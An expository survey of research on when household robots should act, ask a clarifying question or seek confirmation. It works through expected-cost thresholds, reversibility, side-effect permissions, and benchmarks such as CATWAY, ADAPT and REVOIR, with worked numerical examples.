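People don't always give useful answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) accounts for this in a study of robots that have just failed at a task. In a simulator, a robot arm tries to fetch an object and fails because of a problem the researchers introduced, such as a weak grip or a heavy load. The robot can then try the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or ask a person what went wrong before trying a repair.

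A correct repair costs 1 unit. A wrong one adds 10, since the robot has to undo it and start again, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. With p as the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is correct, the expected costs are

acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

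The 0.15 term accounts for uninformative answers, which leave the robot to fall back on its own diagnosis. The two costs are equal when p is about 0.588, so asking is better if the robot diagnoses fewer than about 59% of its failures correctly. At 40% accuracy, the cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, while at 80% it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking.

With perfect answers, the simple rule would put the threshold at 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. Doubtful answers lower it, because a question that may lead nowhere is worth less. If v is the probability of an uninformative answer and w the probability of a wrong one, the general rule is to ask when

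p < 1 − (q + wL) / ((1 − v)L)

With the same v and w, the threshold for the glass falls from 0.5 to about 0.35. A robot that is 40% sure of the cupboard should therefore ask someone who knows the kitchen well, but not a guest who may guess wrong or not know.

The penalty for asking has an even larger effect. When Pathak and Krishna lower it from 3 to 1, the threshold rises to 0.82. When the penalty is 6, the threshold drops to 0.24, and when it is 10, the robot should never ask.

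Six open vision-language models were also given these penalties and chose whether to act or ask. None adjusted its behavior properly as the penalty for asking rose from 1 to 10. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano always asked, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. For grasp failures, Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos-Reason2 diagnosed the cause correctly about 32% of the time, so asking is worthwhile up to a penalty of about 5.3.

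The models could not have applied the rule well anyway, because they had no usable estimate of p. Qwen2.5-VL gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 on every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. The order of the options affected the models' answers more than the evidence did. When Pathak and Krishna moved "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning, the models went from choosing it 78–100% of the time to 0–6% in three of the six cases checked. The same problem could affect any method that, like KnowNo, takes its scores from the letters of a multiple-choice question. Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring how often the robot is right about each type of failure and using that figure as p.

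The study has limits as evidence about housework. The models are fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and each test has only 35 or 36 episodes. The answers come from a script that uses the same words as the robot's list of causes. When the script hinted at the cause in everyday language, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%. Every failure in the study also has one true cause, but a user may have no preference between two mugs. A robot can use the same arithmetic for preferences, but the accuracies measured in these tests don't carry over.

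### A cost rule for household commands

Derner's CATWAY applies the cost rule to household commands, with refusal as a third possible response. It assigns a loss to each response to each kind of command:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability of each kind of command, then picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a command is either clear, with probability p, or ambiguous. Executing it has a loss of 5 if it was ambiguous and 0 if it was clear, so the expected loss is 5(1 − p). Asking has a loss of 1 if the command was clear and 0 if it was ambiguous, so the expected loss is p. Executing is therefore better when p > 5/6, or about 83%. The simple rule with q = 1 and L = 5 gives a threshold of 80%. Derner's threshold is higher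 because he assigns no loss to a question the robot needed to ask. If the loss for asking about a clear command is doubled, his threshold falls to 5/7, or about 71%.

With all four kinds in play, the robot executes a command only if

p_clear > 5p_ambiguous + 2p_infeasible + 18p_unsafe

The weight of 18 makes the robot very sensitive to the estimated probability that a request is unsafe. If it estimates 90% clear, 6% ambiguous, 2% infeasible and 2% unsafe, the right-hand side is 0.70 and it acts. If two percentage points move from clear to unsafe, the right-hand side becomes 1.06 and it asks.

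To estimate these probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the command ten times, then rate it once for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk on scales from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, fitted on 432 labelled household commands, combines the results. The ratings are necessary because the ten answers were unanimous for 74–98% of commands, depending on the model, and so revealed little about the degree of doubt. After ten answers of "clear", the robot must still reserve some probability for the other three kinds of command. If it reserves more than about 3.6% for each, asking has a lower expected loss than acting. In two of Derner's six setups (three models, each with and without reasoning), a robot using only the ten answers exceeded that threshold and asked about every clear command.

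On 441 other household commands, CATWAY's mean loss was 0.28 per command. The same models averaged 0.83 when prompted only to choose between executing, asking and refusing, 0.82 when they wrote a plan directly, and 0.57 when the prompt included the table of losses. Adding the table therefore helped, but less than calculating the decision outside the model.

Derner also compared the cost rule with one similar to KnowNo's, giving both the same estimated probabilities. On household commands, the KnowNo-style rule had a mean loss of 0.38 and the cost rule 0.28. Some advantage was likely because the cost rule is designed to minimize this loss. With two new kinds of robot, in a factory cell and a research building, the losses were almost equal, at 0.059 for the KnowNo-style rule and 0.052 for the cost rule.

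CATWAY's advantage also depends on the mix of commands. Only 41% of the household test commands were clear, and the share is probably larger in a real home. CATWAY executed 72% of the clear commands, while the plain prompt executed 92%. If both asked about the rest, CATWAY asked 28 needless questions per 100 clear commands and the plain prompt asked 8. In a home where nearly every command is clear, the plain prompt might do better, unless the rare mistakes were dangerous.

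The ambiguous commands in the household test all concern preferences, but a good default earns no credit. The robot receives a penalty of 5 for executing an ambiguous command, even if it picks the right cupboard, and the penalty is the same for misplacing glasses as for discarding food.

It would be easy to include defaults in the losses. If a wrong guess has a loss of L and the robot guesses right with probability g, executing an ambiguous command has an average loss of (1 − g)L. Derner's figure of 5 fits a loss of 10 for a wrong guess and a robot that guesses right half the time. If the robot has learned a household habit that holds 90% of the time, the average loss drops to 1, and the robot should act once it is more than 50% sure the command is clear, instead of 83%.

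### Who decides what a mistake costs?

A rule that weighs questions against mistakes needs the owner's preference, because she has to live with both and may reasonably weigh them differently from her neighbor. Its numbers can therefore be chosen rather than measured, which answers the obvious objection that somebody has made them up. Nobody has measured, for example, that a wrong cupboard is twice as bad as a question, and Derner says openly that his losses state a preference rather than an estimate.

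She also has less to specify than the objection suggests, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of L to q. She could give that ratio by answering a question such as "How many needless questions would you put up with to avoid one misplaced glass?" If she says two, the threshold is 0.5, and if she says ten, it is 0.9.

A confidence rule also implies a judgement about how bad a mistake is compared with a question. With two options whose probabilities add up to 1, a cut-off of 0.3 makes the robot ask whenever the probability of its best guess is 0.7 or lower. A rule that weighs mistakes against questions would behave almost the same way if it treated every mistake as being as bad as about 3.3 questions. KnowNo doesn't set that ratio explicitly, but a robot with this cut-off applies it to both the glass and the rice.

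The next table shows how far the threshold moves with the owner's priorities. The robot asks when its confidence is below the figure shown.

| Cost of a question | Glass in the wrong cupboard (L = 2) | Wrong milk in the coffee (L = 5) | Wanted food thrown away (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Never ask | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Never ask | Never ask | 0.75 |

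For the glass, a modest difference in priorities can reverse the decision. A robot that is 60% sure of the cupboard should ask if the burden of a question to the owner is 0.5 and act if it is 1, with the switch at 0.8. A robot that is 80% sure about throwing out the rice should ask first unless that burden exceeds 4. The exact figures therefore matter most when mistakes are minor, so choosing them poorly does little harm in those cases.

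Derner tried ten other sets of losses to see how much his results depended on the figures he had chosen. In one, the loss for asking a question was one point higher unless the command was ambiguous, and CATWAY's mean household loss rose from 0.28 to 0.43. Under every set, CATWAY still beat the three simpler ways of using the models in at least 17 of 18 household comparisons, though he did not give the models the new losses and let them choose again. Changing the losses requires no retraining, because CATWAY estimates the probabilities separately. An owner tired of questions could raise the loss for asking, and the robot would ask less from the next command on.

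A wrong value of p is harder to correct. Suppose a robot is 90% confident about which milk its owner wants but is right only 60% of the time. With q = 1 and L = 5, it will act, and its true expected loss will be 0.4 × 5 = 2, twice the loss from asking. If the owner tries to prevent this by raising L, the robot will also ask on mornings when it does know which milk the owner wants.

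## When is an action reversible enough to try first?

If risk and reversibility should decide, the robot acts without asking when a wrong guess is easy to undo, and asks before doing anything irreversible. At the supper table, it can put the glass in whichever cupboard seems more likely, but it should ask before throwing away any rice unless it has the 95% confidence calculated earlier.

Letting a robot try reversible actions without asking is attractive because the robot can apply this rule in a home it has never seen. A language model can learn from general text that food can't be recovered from the compost and that glasses are easy to move, so the robot doesn't need to know which cupboard this family uses for them. But how hard a mistake is to undo also depends on whether somebody notices it in time and who has to fix it.

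### The parts of a mistake

Suppose the robot leaves the cheese out after supper because it guesses that someone will want more. If the guess is wrong and the user notices, she puts the cheese in the fridge. If she doesn't notice, it spoils overnight. Let d be the probability that she notices in time, u the loss from undoing the mistake and h the loss from a mistake she misses. The average loss from a wrong guess is then

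L = d·u + (1 − d)·h

Suppose u is 2 and h is 10. If she would notice nine times in ten, L is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. If she would notice only half the time, L is 6. If asking a question has a loss of 1, the robot should act above about 64% confidence in the first case and 83% in the second. A robot that is 75% confident should leave the cheese out while she is still in the kitchen, but if she is on her way to bed, it should ask.

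Many household actions are reversible only for a short time. The user can take a handmade plate out of the dishwasher until the programme starts, and she can retrieve a covered tub of rice from the bin until the bag goes out. The robot can therefore load the dishwasher now and start it later. Once nobody can undo a mistake, noticing it doesn't help, so the loss is h whatever the value of d.

The robot can also raise d by telling the user what it has done. Suppose the robot is 75% confident about the cheese and the user would otherwise notice half of its mistakes. Acting silently has an expected loss of 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, and asking has a loss of 1. If a remark such as "I've left the cheese out" raises d to 0.9, the expected loss is 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.7, plus any bother the remark causes. Telling her is better than asking if that bother is below 0.3, which seems plausible for a short remark that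 needs no answer, but remarks about every chore would soon become a nuisance.

### Pouring less than the best guess

Pouring too little juice is easier to fix than pouring too much, because the robot can add more to the glass but can't easily return the extra to the carton. It should therefore pour less than its best estimate of what the user wants.

Let F(x) be the probability that she wants x millilitres or less, c_over the loss from each millilitre too many and c_under the loss from each millilitre too few. When x millilitres are in the glass, there is a probability F(x) that she already has enough, in which case one more millilitre adds a loss of c_over. Otherwise it saves c_under. The robot should keep pouring until the two balance:

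c_over · F(x) = c_under · (1 − F(x))

F(x) = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

Statisticians call the amount that satisfies this a quantile. If each extra millilitre is three times as bad as each missing one, F(x) should be 1/4. If the person is equally likely to want any amount from 100 to 300 ml, there is a one-in-four chance that they want less than 150 ml, so the robot should pour 150 ml and offer more. If each missing millilitre counts as 1, the expected loss is 75 at 150 ml and 100 at 200 ml, the midpoint of the range.

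This rule assumes that the loss grows with every missing millilitre. But a user might mind only having to deal with the robot again, whether her glass is 20 ml or 100 ml short. Suppose a top-up always gives her exactly what she wants, and the bother of it is as bad as t millilitres too many. With the same range of wishes, once the robot has poured x ml, each further millilitre has a 1 in 200 chance of avoiding a top-up and a chance of (x − 100)/200 of being unwanted. The expected benefit and loss are equal at x = 100 + t, which is the best first pour. If a top-up is as bad as 50 ml too many, that is again 150 ml. If it is as bad as 120 ml too many, the best first pour is 220 ml, above the middle of the range. Pouring short is right only if getting more is easy, as it is while the robot is still there with the carton.

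Better still, the robot can pour slowly until the user says "stop". This removes most of the guessing, provided she is watching and the robot reacts quickly.

The planner must also be able to specify an amount. In the household scene Derner gives his language models, the pouring action has a source and a target but no quantity, so a planner limited to that action could not choose to pour half a glass.

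Some chores can start with a step that is safe to take before the robot knows what the user wants. When clearing the table, it can carry the leftovers to the counter and cover them, which is useful whether or not she wants to keep them. She may have said what she wants by the time the robot has cleared everything else. If not, it can ask one question about all the leftovers. The drawback is that she may come back to a counter full of covered dishes and have to make a decision she had hoped to avoid.

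### Permission to change other things

A robot can also make mistakes with objects the user didn't mention. It may have to move a laptop to clear the table or cross a clean rug to reach the sink. Researchers call changes to such objects side effects.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the robot has three lists: things it may change, things it must not change and things it doesn't know whether it may change. The robot treats everything on the third list as off limits until the user says otherwise. Asking about every item would be tedious, so the robot first works out which ones matter.

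In one example, a robot has to reach a switch. The shortest route crosses a carpet. The other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box. The robot finds the best plan for each set of permissions the user might give, and considers asking only about things that at least one of these plans would change. None of the plans touches a third box or an outer door, so it never asks about them. If it can ask about only a few items, it chooses the group with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked about a different group of the same size.

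In one extension, the user may let the robot open the door on condition that it closes it again. With two questions allowed, a simpler method asks whether the door is off limits and whether the robot would have to close it afterwards, while the minimax-regret method asks about the door and the carpet. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so the robot gains little from learning that it can leave the door open. It does better to assume that it must undo any change that is easy to undo, and to ask about changes like dirt on the carpet.

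Zhang and colleagues tested the basic method without human participants, in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. The method found the same questions as an exhaustive search in less time, and its advantage over the simpler method was greatest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. The worst-case criterion does not account for how likely the user is to object, so a robot could use up a question on a rug that almost nobody would mind it crossing.

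The 2018 method for choosing questions assumes that the robot already has one acceptable plan and wants a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption. The robot asks about one item at a time until it finds an acceptable plan or establishes that none exists. The plan must also achieve the goal, because otherwise the robot could avoid all side effects by standing still.

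To adapt one of their examples to housework, suppose the robot must move a laptop to either the sofa or a shelf. It estimates a 50% chance that the user will let it touch the laptop and a 60% chance that the user will approve each place. If it asks about a place first, because the user is more likely to say yes, it will ask 2.24 questions on average. If it asks about the laptop first, it will average 1.7, because a no rules out both plans.

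Permission alone doesn't tell the robot how bad a mistake would be. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot learns this too. In the paper's example, breaking a vase is a mild side effect on carpet (a penalty of 5) and a severe one on a hard floor (a penalty of 10). If the user says only that an action is unacceptable, the robot records it as severe. A household robot that learned this way could become as cautious about misplacing a glass as about discarding food, unless the user also told it how much each mistake mattered. The robot in the paper can ask for this detail, or for a correction, a demonstration or a choice between two actions. It chooses a format based on how much it would learn, how much effort the user would have to make and how likely she is to respond. The paper assumes that any response is immediate and accurate,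 which is optimistic when the user is resting after supper.

The user can also rearrange the room. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider changes such as moving a table or removing a rug, which are worthwhile if the harm they prevent outweighs the effort. The effort is easier to justify when one change helps on many evenings. In the supper example, a family could set aside a fridge shelf for leftovers that the robot isn't sure about. The robot would then have a reversible option every night, and somebody could clear the shelf once a week.

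Most of this work models the home as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that the same problem may become important for symbolic planners, which build plans from explicit descriptions of what each action does.

### Confirming an explicit order

Even an explicit order can be a mistake, as when a user says "throw out the rice" but means the pasta. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) argues that a robot designed to preserve human power would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command.

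One approach measures a person's power by the range of goals she could achieve, without assuming that the robot knows which goals she has. If she can be certain of achieving any one of k goals, her power is log₂ k bits. While the rice is in the fridge, she can eat it tomorrow or throw it out, so she has 1 bit of power. Once it is gone, she has 0 bits. The robot therefore has a reason to delay when she tells it to throw the rice out, but it must eventually obey, because otherwise throwing the rice out would not be one of her options.

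In their worked example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and picks the wrong one with probability ε each time she speaks. The robot commits to acting after one order and k − 1 confirmations. If she fails to confirm, the process starts again. Each step of delay multiplies the value of success by γ. The best k is the one that maximizes

γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this gives 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. One confirmation is best. A second would catch a few more mistakes, but it would add delay and give her another chance to answer wrongly.

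An error rate of one in ten seems high for an order about leftovers. At one in a hundred, the same formula gives 0.9801 for obeying immediately and 0.9796 for asking once, so the robot should obey immediately. The formula also ignores the annoyance of confirming, which would count further against asking. However, it treats wrongly keeping the rice as being as bad as wrongly discarding it. If the robot wrongly keeps the rice, she can still throw it out tomorrow, so only the order to discard it needs confirmation. The argument best supports confirming orders that are irreversible and either harmful to get wrong or easy to mishear.

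Another problem with counting options is that some are worthless to the user. Someone who never eats leftovers loses nothing she values when the robot empties the dish, but the basic measure gives all possible goals equal weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could instead weight goals by what it learns about people's wishes. Their argument is theoretical, and they have not tested it on people or robots.

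The wording of a confirmation probably matters too. In the second round of Derner's test, the robot has always asked, "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?" For some commands, the user replies only that she meant what she said. Someone who said "rice" when she meant "pasta" might well give that reply without noticing her mistake. Asking "Shall I throw out all of tonight's rice?" would give her a better chance of catching it.

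### When small mistakes add up

A robot that acts first could make so many reversible mistakes that it creates more work than it saves. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, studied this with simulated robots that move objects around a home without being asked. These robots have to guess what the user is trying to do and how she wants it done, so they are likely to make more mistakes than a robot following a command.

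The simulation covers three households over several weeks, with routines based on descriptions people supplied. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, simulates the user. The simulated user can accept the robot's move, put the object back, or move it to where it is needed. If the robot puts a cereal bowl on the counter when the user had planned to eat at the dining table, the user might leave it there and carry it over later, or make the cereal at the counter.

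Patel and Chernova compared what the user did with what she would have done alone. The net saving is the number of moves the robot spared her minus the number she made to undo its mistakes. They separately counted the moves that became harder because an object was not where she expected it. Both figures below are percentages of the moves she would have made alone.

| Method | Net moves saved | Moves made harder |
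|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7 | 11.7 |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 10.6 |
| Plain language model | −174.5 | 62.1 |
| Perfect foresight | 44.4 | 8.2 |

GAP, Patel and Chernova's own method, groups the user's past actions into goals, such as making breakfast, and predicts her next steps. The earlier methods SLaTe-PRO and STREAK predict where objects will move. With STREAK, a user made about 260 moves for every 100 she would have made alone, even though each mistake was easy to undo.

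The problem didn't show up in tests on recorded behavior, where SLaTe-PRO and STREAK both scored above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards useful moves and penalizes wrong and missed ones. With a user who reacted, they scored 0.216 and 0.002. A wrong move puts the home in a state the robot hasn't learned about, which makes another wrong move more likely. The robots also retrained every five days on data that included their own mistakes. But leaving out the moves that the user rejected made the results worse in tests with a simpler scripted user. In their discussion of STREAK, Patel and Chernova report that net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points and the share of moves made harder rose by 19.1 points.

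They also give a simple model of how one error leads to more. Suppose a robot starts with an error rate of 10%, and each error adds one percentage point. After 90 errors it will be wrong every time. The model assumes that nothing brings the error rate back down, which is too pessimistic for a robot that learns from being corrected. When the user undoes a placement, GAP lowers its estimate of how likely she is to accept it and avoids repeating it for a while.

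GAP was helpful without being very accurate. About 62% of its moves towards the user's current goal were right, as were 53% of those that prepared for a later one. If a right move saves the user one action and a wrong one takes her one action to undo, the robot saves her work overall when more than half its moves are right. This supports acting on fairly weak guesses when the worst result is a bowl in the wrong place. But the user may also have to look for misplaced objects, and if that adds more than about 1.5 ordinary moves' worth of effort each time, GAP makes more work than it saves. Patel and Chernova don't measure that effort, and they acknowledge that studies with real users are still necessary.

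Asking can also be worthwhile when a mistake would be repeated, even if a single mistake would not justify it. Suppose the robot is 80% sure which cupboard the glasses belong in, misplacing them has a loss of 2, and asking has a loss of 1. For one evening, acting is better because its expected loss is only 0.4. But if the user silently moves the glasses each time and the robot never finds out, the expected loss over 30 evenings is 12, and asking once on the first evening would be far better. If the robot learns from its first mistake, because she corrects it or it sees her move the glasses, the expected loss stays at 0.4 and acting first is still better than asking.

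### Who has to undo it?

In the formula for L, u depends on the user as well as the action, because the user usually has to undo the mistake. For someone who uses a wheelchair, a glass on a high shelf may be out of reach. If this raises u from 2 to 8, with h = 10 and d = 0.9, L rises from 2.8 to 8.2 and the threshold for acting rises from 64% to 88%. A robot should not treat glasses as easy to move just because most people can move them.

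The robot could undo the action itself. If it remembers where everything was, the user only has to say "put that back", and u may be smaller than the bother of answering a question. This won't help someone who finds speaking difficult unless she has another way to signal, such as a button.

Noticing mistakes can also take work. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that learning from corrections requires constant human oversight, and Patel and Chernova count monitoring among the burdens of an untrusted robot. The user has to do this work even when the robot gets everything right. For a robot that is 90% confident about the cheese, raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the user's burden by only 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.32 on average, about a third of the effort of answering one question. Few people would supervise a robot for so little benefit. The robot should therefore estimate d as the chance that she would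 notice the mistake without watching for it.

### Damage that undoing leaves behind

Some actions are easy to reverse physically but still do harm. A robot looking for a phone charger could open a bedside drawer in front of a visitor, who would still have seen what was inside after the robot closed it. A widow might be upset to find that the robot had put her husband's mug with the ones for guests, even if she could put it back in a second.

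The formula can allow for this with a term r for harm that remains after the object is back in place:

L = r + d·u + (1 − d)·h

If r is 15 and the other figures are the same as for the attentive user, L is 17.8, and the robot should be about 94% confident before it acts. We can therefore defend the reversibility position against this objection by counting effects on people as well as objects. But the robot then needs to know that the drawer is private or that the mug matters, and it can't learn this from how easily they move. For the drawer, it needs some knowledge of what people generally consider private, and for the mug, some knowledge of this user.

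Asking can do the same harm as acting. If the user's medication is on the table when guests arrive, moving it to an open counter may reveal an illness, but so may asking aloud where it should go. The robot would do better to clear the rest of the table and ask when the user is alone.

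## How much does asking improve the result?

Even a private question about someone's medication interrupts her, so the answer should lead to a better result than a guess would. Patel and colleagues built ADAPT to measure this improvement, using breakfast as the chore. In their tests, a language-model planner that never asked satisfied about 28% of the user's preferences, while one that asked before every action satisfied about 51%. Better questions would satisfy only some of the remaining preferences.

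### Breakfast in a text-based kitchen

ADAPT has eight tasks, such as "Prepare omelette for breakfast" and "Make toast and coffee for breakfast". The kitchen exists only as text. The planner starts with a list of rooms and furniture and has to search for the food and utensils. Apart from a few fixed items, each of the 232 movable objects has a 70% chance of being in the home, so almond milk may be available in one session but not the next. After each action, the program returns the result, and after each question, it returns an answer from the simulated user.

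Each of the 16 users has between 10 and 19 standing preferences. One user, Ron, wants milk in the bowl before the cereal, and coffee before the food so he can drink it while he waits. Another wants fruit, then nuts, then granola on a sweet breakfast, and milk next to the coffee but not in it. A third is vegan and eats at a standing desk. A planner that relied on conventions would get many of these preferences wrong.

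At the end of a session, hand-written programs check which preferences the breakfast satisfied (p₊) and which it violated (p₋), ignoring any that didn't apply. The score is the *preference satisfaction rate*, the share of a user's applicable preferences that the finished task respects:

preference satisfaction rate = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)

If the user asked for tea and toast and the planner never makes the tea, every preference about tea counts as violated. The score therefore depends on how well the planner cooks as well as on how much it knows about the user. All preferences also carry equal weight, so serving real eggs to the vegan lowers the score no more than pouring Ron's cereal before his milk.

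### Learning to ask from a model that knows

Patel and colleagues also devised Reflection-DPO, a way of training a planner to ask. It uses two copies of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, a "teacher" that has the user's list of preferences and a "student" that doesn't. The student prepares a breakfast, and at each step the teacher supplies the action it would have taken instead.

In one example, the student is about to ask Ron which cereal he would like, while the teacher turns on the coffee machine because Ron wants his coffee first. The student can't know this because the order of serving hasn't come up in the conversation. If it learned to copy the teacher, it would start the coffee first without knowing whether a user wanted that.

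The reflection step gives the student a question to learn instead. The student sees both actions and suggests a question that might have led it to the teacher's. Since it tends to suggest one even when it isn't missing anything, the program tests whether the question is useful:

Δ = P(teacher's action | conversation and question) − P(teacher's action | conversation)

The student assigns both probabilities. If the teacher put almonds on the cereal, a question about toppings should make that action more likely, but a question about the bowl should not. If the student already assigns the teacher's action a higher probability than its own, the program trains the student on the teacher's action without testing a question. Otherwise, it tests a question and trains the student on that question if Δ is above a set threshold. If Δ is not above the threshold, the program uses the teacher's action,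 unless the student assigns it a much lower probability than its own, in which case the program discards the example.

The student then learns from about 5,000 of these examples through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen action more likely relative to the student's original action. Patel and colleagues trained on 12 users and held back the other four, rotating the groups so that every user was new in one round. The trained student satisfied 44.1% of preferences for users from the training group and 42.9% for new ones, asking roughly ten questions per breakfast. The two rates are close because the student is never given anyone's list of preferences, so it learns how to find out what people like, which also works for new users.

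Without the reflection step, the rates fell to 17.5% and 16.5%, well below the 28% for an untrained planner that never asks. The planner without reflection asked only around one question per breakfast. Presumably it had learned to act as confidently as the teacher, even on preferences it could only guess.

Reflection-DPO does not penalize asking, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it asks more than it needs to. For each breakfast, the trained planner asks on average four or five more questions than there are relevant preferences.

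### Working out what an answer is worth

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published in September 2026, presents REVOIR, a method that needs no training. Before deciding whether to ask a question, REVOIR estimates how much the answer would improve the result. In the version that did best on ADAPT, the language model writes 16 short statements that might be true of the user, such as "prefers butter over oil", and gives each a probability. It then proposes three questions.

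For each question, REVOIR makes up four possible users by drawing statements according to their probabilities. It predicts how each of them would answer and updates the probabilities as if it had heard that answer. It then plans a breakfast, predicts the state of the kitchen afterwards and estimates the preference satisfaction rate. The average estimate, less the cost of asking, is the value of the question. REVOIR compares the best question with the breakfast it would make now:

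ask if (expected value of acting after the answer) − (cost of the exchange) > (value of acting now)

If it asks, the real answer updates the probabilities and the process starts again. If not, it makes the breakfast.

REVOIR estimates the result and not just the uncertainty, and a small example shows why this matters. Suppose a robot is 80% sure that the user wants hot coffee rather than iced. Getting this right is worth 10 points, getting it wrong is worth nothing, and asking takes away 1 point. Acting now is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. Asking "Hot or iced?" is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot should ask.

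Now suppose it could ask only whether she has been for a run, as she does on half of all mornings. If she has, the chance that she wants hot coffee is 65%, and if she hasn't, it is 95%. The answer tells the robot something about what she wants. We can measure this with entropy, which is highest when the options are equally likely and zero when the robot is certain:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Before the question, H is 0.72 bits. After it, H is 0.93 bits if she ran and 0.29 if she didn't, or 0.61 on average. The difference of 0.11 bits is the expected *information gain*. But hot coffee is the better guess in both cases, so the robot would make it whatever she said. It would be right 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 95% = 80% of the time, the same as before. The question therefore has no value even though it reduces uncertainty, and asking it lowers the score by a point.

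Some methods choose questions by information gain and keep asking until the model is certain enough. REIGN, a variant of REVOIR built for comparison, chooses questions to increase certainty, while REVOIR chooses them to improve the result. On CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR with the small model Llama 3.1 8B reached its best accuracy, 0.55 out of 1, with about 5.6 questions. REIGN asked up to nine and stayed just below 0.54. The difference in accuracy is slight, but REIGN's extra questions did not make it more accurate than REVOIR. REIGN was not tested on ADAPT, so this comparison doesn't cover household chores.

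### Two questions or twenty-two

The table shows the percentage of preferences satisfied on ADAPT and the average number of questions per breakfast. All the planners use Llama 3.1 70B. "Familiar" users belong to the training group and "new" users do not. For planners that learn nothing from the training group, the two columns differ only in which users were tested.

| Planner | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
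|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Untrained, free to ask | 34.7 | 34.3 | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1 | 42.9 | 10 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2 |
| Always asks | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2 |
| Teacher, knows the preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

About 5.5 preferences apply to each breakfast, and the planner that always asks satisfies roughly 1.35 more of them than the planner that never asks. It asks 16 questions for each extra preference it satisfies, which is too many unless the preference is very important. REVOIR without examples achieves nearly the same improvement with about one and a half questions per extra preference. However, its questions are meant to be open-ended, so each may take more effort to answer than a yes-or-no question.

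The comparison isn't quite even, because REVOIR asks all its questions before it touches anything, while the other planners can ask as they cook. Its designers regard this as a handicap, since REVOIR can't ask about a choice it discovers halfway through. Asking first may also help, because REVOIR cooks from a short summary of likely preferences, but the other planners have to find the answers in a long record of searches and actions.

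The examples in REVOIR's prompt give it a clearer advantage. They are the full preference lists of the 12 familiar users, so when REVOIR serves one of them, the prompt already contains that user's own list. Reflection-DPO could not consult these lists. The 56.0% for new users is therefore the fairer figure, although it varied across the four groups of new users, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Even with new users, the examples show REVOIR what kinds of preferences ADAPT's users tend to have.

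The version without examples also gets some help from its prompt, which lists nine areas to consider, including toppings, side dishes, cooking fat and serving style. These resemble the preferences that ADAPT tests. Another version works with six complete imaginary users instead of separate statements, and its prompt has no such list. Without examples, it scored 33–36%, about the same as an ordinary planner. The REVOIR paper attributes the difference to keeping a separate probability for each preference, but the list may well account for some of it.

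REVOIR also acts on guesses it hasn't asked about. If the prompt includes a reminder that people often like fruit on a sweet breakfast, REVOIR may add fruit and satisfy a preference without asking. The results include no version of REVOIR with its questions turned off, so we can't tell how much of its improvement over the planner that never asks comes from the answers and how much from better defaults.

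### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Constant asking still leaves many preferences unmet because the planner makes mistakes even when it knows what the person wants. The teacher has the whole list of preferences and doesn't need to ask, yet it misses 34.5% of them. In one kind of failure, it fetches the butter and toasts the bread but never butters the toast. In another, it relies on a misleading name that it chose itself. For example, it could beat some eggs, name the result "cheese omelette batter" and go on as if it had added the cheese.

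The planner that always asks misses 47.9% of familiar users' preferences. If it failed to apply the information it had as often as the teacher does, it would still miss about 34.5% even with complete information, which is about seven-tenths of its current misses. The other 13.4 percentage points would come from not finding out what the user wanted. This split is only an estimate, because nobody counted how many of the missed preferences the user had already explained. A long series of questions and answers could also make the planner overlook information more often than the teacher does.

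Some of its questions were wasted. Patel and colleagues found that it often asked about the state of the kitchen, such as whether the stove was on medium heat, which it could have checked itself. The simulated user may also have held back some answers. It was instructed to keep the robot to the dishes in the task, but several users want toast or bacon with their eggs.

A robot that doesn't know the handmade plates need washing by hand should ask or learn. But if the user has already told it and it still puts them in the dishwasher, asking again will only annoy her.

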